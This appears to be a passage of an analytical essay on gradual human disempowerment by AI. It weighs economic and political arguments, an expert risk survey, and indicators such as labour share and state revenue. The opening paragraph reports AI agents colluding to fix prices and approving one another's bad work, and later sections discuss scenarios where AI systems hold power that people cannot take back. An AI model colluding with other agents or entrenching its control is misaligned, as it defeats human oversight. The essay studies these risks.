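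The experiments so far partly support both sides. Agents have colluded to fix prices and approved one another's bad work, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. But in the company that doubled its output of code, AI reviewers took over much of the checking without a visible loss of quality. AI can probably police AI in work where people can later find out whether the AI inspectors were right, because people can then stop using the ones that miss problems. This kind of policing is least reliable for the slow, society-wide changes this section covers, where nobody may ever find out.

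### Whether production needs customers

The economist Alex Imas and others have raised an objection based on demand. If AI took everyone's job, companies' customers would have no money to spend. The automated economy would then stop growing for lack of sales, unless wages or payments to the public continued.

No single company has much reason to avoid automating just because laid-off workers buy less. If Marlow Fittings dismisses its forty staff, it saves forty salaries and loses at most forty customers for its taps. Every other employer can make the same calculation, so the loss of demand wouldn't stop companies from automating, though it would give governments a reason to act.

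The economy also has other buyers. Owners can spend their profits, governments can spend their taxes, and companies can buy from one another. Suppose consumer spending starts at 70 per cent of an economy and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the whole economy grows by 20 per cent a year because companies keep buying robots and data centres. After ten years, people consume about a third more, but their spending has fallen to 15 per cent of the total. Companies would still want their business, but much less than today.

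Alexander considered whether companies could do without people altogether. In a simple example, one company makes mining robots from steel and another uses those robots to make steel. If a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 12 tonnes before it wears out, the two companies can grow by 20 per cent with each generation of robots, or 38-fold in twenty generations, without any other customers.

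Alexander doubted that anyone would build such a loop on purpose. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to those companies, so each should serve a human want, directly or indirectly. People should also be the "stockholders of last resort", since the first investors were human. But Alexander was not sure of this, and thought the original purpose could be lost along a long supply chain. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the final customer, and each passes on 99 per cent of what the next one really needs, only 37 per cent of that purpose reaches the mine.

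A small loop has already formed by accident, when two sellers' pricing programs pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. It did no harm because nobody had to buy the book. A dangerous loop would need to control land, energy and factories, and owners or governments would have to let it keep them. The demand objection is therefore a good argument against an economy drifting away from people by accident, but it does little to rule out an economy in which most people have little influence.

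### A few people in charge instead of machines

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, accepts much of the reasoning about workers and taxes but expects power to go to whoever controls the AI. The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens. Governments and companies that earned their income from AI would likewise have little reason to invest in ordinary people.

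This could happen even if AI systems never disobeyed anyone. A ruler with loyal AI soldiers would have no guards who might refuse an order, and an owner with loyal AI staff would have no employees who might strike or talk to a journalist. The possibility also fits the AI-run companies that exist so far, since people own all of them.

One reply is that the few people in power would come to depend on AI just as everyone else did. A president who knew only what AI advisers reported would have formal authority but little real control. *What failure looks like* describes a future in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. Competition would also give rival rulers or billionaires a reason to let AI make decisions faster than a person could follow.

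Which outcome is more likely depends largely on whether AI systems reliably obey. Power will tend to go to the people who command them if they do, but it may go to the systems themselves if they don't. Making AI more obedient could therefore reduce the danger of AI systems taking power but increase the danger of a few people holding it, unless many people share control over the AI.

### Whether a society could take control back

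People could hand authority to AI systems and later take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to restore their influence. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment therefore has to explain why elections, replacement systems and human institutions would all fail to restore it.

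Lost skills alone probably wouldn't make the change permanent, even if nearly every company had given up its human buyers. Suppose an economy needs a million human buyers and has only 40,000 left. If each trained buyer can train two more a year, the number triples annually and passes a million in three years. Starting from 400, it would take just over seven years. Those years could be very expensive, but a society determined to recover the skill could do so.

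Opposition is a more serious obstacle. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. Together the workers would be much more powerful than humanity, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI workers, would oppose going back. In one version of Critch's story, governments could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. The opposition in Critch's story doesn't require AI to rebel, because a government that proposed to switch off the systems that grow and deliver food would lose the next election.

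Governments might also lose the ability to notice the problem. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that AI systems built to hold attention would keep governments busy with visible crises. Experts on slow-moving problems would leave or move to emergency work, and governments would hand more decisions to AI because people seemed slow. The values built into those systems would stay fixed while people's values changed. In Sahoo's simulations, human institutions lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years. Measures such as a formal right to contest AI decisions delay this loss to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it.

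The simulations show what follows from Sahoo's assumptions, but they are not evidence that real governments behave this way. A simpler calculation shows how sensitive such dates are. If a government's capacity shrinks by 5 per cent a year, it halves in about 14 years. If countermeasures reduce the loss to 3 per cent a year, it halves in about 23. If the government also spends enough on training and recruitment to replace the lost capacity, capacity never halves. Sahoo in effect accepts that countermeasures can change the outcome, since the paper proposes protected budgets for long-term work and a requirement that people make some important decisions themselves, even when AI would be faster.

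### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk from AI over the following five years. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. In the study, a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy.

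The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no further measures. Loss of human agency, the category closest to gradual disempowerment, was not among the five they rated most severe. Assuming practical countermeasures, they put all 24 risks above 5 per cent but only five above 10 per cent. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so their estimate for it with countermeasures lies between 5 and 10 per cent.

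Extreme centralisation of power was on both lists. Competition between AI developers and between states tied for the highest severity score, with a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophe if nobody did more. So the experts worried more about rivalry and concentrated power than about people in general losing their influence.

The five-year limit partly explains this, because a process that took until 2045 would hardly count. The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than a million deaths, so it is hard to tell what kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind. Critch's own 2024 estimate, which *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes, is far higher, at a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result, most likely after 2040. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Critch's is one researcher's judgment about a longer period and a worse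 outcome.

### Signs that would tell these views apart

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money these systems spend unsupervised. Few companies publish such data. Governments already collect figures on wages and taxes, which would show whether the first half of the loop was under way.

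| Sign | If people are losing control to AI | If owners and voters keep control | If a few people take control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Falls a long way | May also fall | Falls a long way |
| Taxes on AI-run companies | Companies supply most state revenue and block increases | Voters can still raise them | Rulers or a few owners set them |
| Automated functions after a serious failure | Stay with AI | Sometimes return to people | Return if those in power want it |
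| Disputes between owners and AI managers | AI managers usually get their way | Owners usually get their way | A small group of owners gets its way |

A fall in labour's share of income would suggest that the economy needed workers less, but it would be consistent with all three views. The share can also fall for other reasons. On one official measure, labour's share of American business income fell by several percentage points after 2000, long before AI agents existed. A fall of twenty percentage points within a decade would be much harder to explain without AI.

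The sources of state revenue are a better indicator of political change. The US federal government gets roughly five-sixths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, and only about a tenth from corporate income tax. If those proportions reversed, the best test of the loop would be the next attempt to raise taxes on AI-run companies against their wishes. A successful increase would be evidence against it. Analysts would also have to look closely at individual taxes, since these include taxes on dividends and capital gains, which could rise as wages fell.

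People still take automated functions back. The payments company Klarna, which had said its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents, began recruiting people for that work again in 2025. Australia's government gave up Robodebt, an automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, after a legal challenge, and agreed in 2020 to repay hundreds of millions of dollars. In both cases, plenty of people could still do the work, and the system did not run a whole organisation.

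A useful measure would be how often companies and governments return a function from AI systems to people after a serious failure, and whether this becomes rarer as the systems improve. Replacing one AI system with another would not count. A decline would be hard to interpret, because better systems should fail less often and give people fewer reasons to intervene. The clearest evidence that people had lost control would be cases where owners or voters clearly wanted a function back and could not get it.
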